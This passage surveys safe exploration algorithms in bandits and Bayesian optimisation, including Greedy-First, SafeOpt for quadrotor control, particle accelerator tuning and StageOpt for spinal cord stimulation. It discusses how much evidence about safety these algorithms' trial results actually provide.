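Even in these cases, a greedy learner often succeeds, but in some runs it fails and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Bastani and colleagues therefore proposed Greedy-First, which starts greedy and monitors how much each arm's data varies. If the smallest eigenvalue of an arm's data matrix falls below $\lambda_0t/4$ in round $t$, Greedy-First switches to a method that explores deliberately. A doctor could also take this as a warning and decide whether the neglected drug is worth testing.

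In simulations of two arms with a constant term over 10,000 rounds, Greedy-First switched to deliberate exploration in only 69 of 1,000 runs in one version of the problem and 139 of 1,000 in another. It had lower average regret than both the purely greedy learner and the methods that always explored, so most of the exploration in those methods was unnecessary.

A greedy learner, which never explores deliberately, can still be unsafe. Least squares gives a proper estimate for a drug only after at least as many patients have received it as there are features, and Bastani and colleagues describe the learner's choices up to that point as essentially random. After that, the learner gives each patient the drug with the best estimate, without checking how bad the result might be.

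Tests by Bastani and colleagues on medical records show that a method can do well on average while failing a small group of patients. On two of the four data sets, the greedy learner and Greedy-First did best. On a third, the greedy learner got stuck on a poor policy. The fourth covered patients taking warfarin, with doses grouped into low, medium and high. There the greedy learner had the lowest regret of all the methods, including a version of linear UCB, but it never assigned anyone the high dose. Few patients needed that dose, so these mistakes hardly affected the average. Bastani and colleagues note that the greedy learner would do poorly if mistakes on these patients counted for more.

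All of these were simulations on existing records. The researchers knew the correct answer for each patient, and no patient received a dose because an algorithm had chosen it.

### Trials on machines

Amani and colleagues tested Safe-LUCB on generated problems. SafeOpt and its relatives, which also limit every action, have been tested on real equipment. Each trial starts from settings that an engineer or doctor already trusts.

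Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft. The usual form of Bayesian optimisation, which tries the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, often tests unstable controllers early on. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead required the lower bound on performance to stay above a threshold, reasoning that an unstable controller would typically perform far below it. They report that the method found optimal settings without any failures in the experiments.

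Berkenkamp and colleagues used a slightly different version of SafeOpt from the one in the original proof. They dropped the limit on how steeply performance can change, because in practice it is one more number to tune, and set the half-width of each interval to two standard deviations. If the statistical model is right, true performance falls below the lower bound about 2.3% of the time. An aircraft can survive some of these errors, because performance slightly below the threshold doesn't necessarily cause a crash.

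Errors matter more when there are many constraints. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues tuned two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, a free-electron laser and a proton accelerator. They adjusted up to 16 settings under 224 constraints and limited how far the settings could move in one step. They describe the results on both machines as promising.

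With bounds of two standard deviations, about five of 224 constraints would have a wrong bound at any given setting, on average. The simplest way to keep the chance of even one wrong bound below 1% is to allow each an error probability of about one in 22,400. This requires wider bounds, which leave the learner few settings to try unless the machine is far from most of its limits. Restricting step size also helps, because a small step is less likely to take the machine far beyond a limit even if a bound is wrong.

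### Trials with patients

In spinal cord stimulation, doctors send electrical pulses through implanted electrodes to help paralysed patients move. A bad pattern of pulses can be painful or set back recovery. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) introduced StageOpt, which first expands the set of safe settings, then searches it for the best one. The researchers used it to choose electrode patterns for one tetraplegic patient who was practising gripping. For each pattern, they exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths.

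The patient had 564 trials over ten weeks, and StageOpt did not choose any unsafe patterns. If the trials were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.5% of its choices were unsafe, but they were not, since they all came from one person and each depended on earlier results. The trials are even weaker evidence of how often the method would harm a different patient.

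StageOpt clearly did better than the physicians' best choice only after about 400 trials, or roughly the seventh week if the trials were evenly spread. Its caution had a drawback for the patient, who spent most of the study with patterns that were not clearly better than the ones the physicians already knew. Some of the later improvement could also have come from practice, which a study of one patient cannot rule out.

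*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a later experiment in which researchers tried to activate one muscle without activating the others. They scored each pattern by the chosen muscle's response divided by one plus the total response of the rest. They began with 132 trials of settings that therapists commonly use. The algorithm chose 441 of the next 504 trials, and a therapist chose the other 63.

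The algorithm could recommend only electrode arrangements that agreed with clinical experience, each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds, and therapists supervised all the trials. These precautions limit the harm from a wrong confidence bound, but they make it hard to tell how safe the algorithm would be without them.
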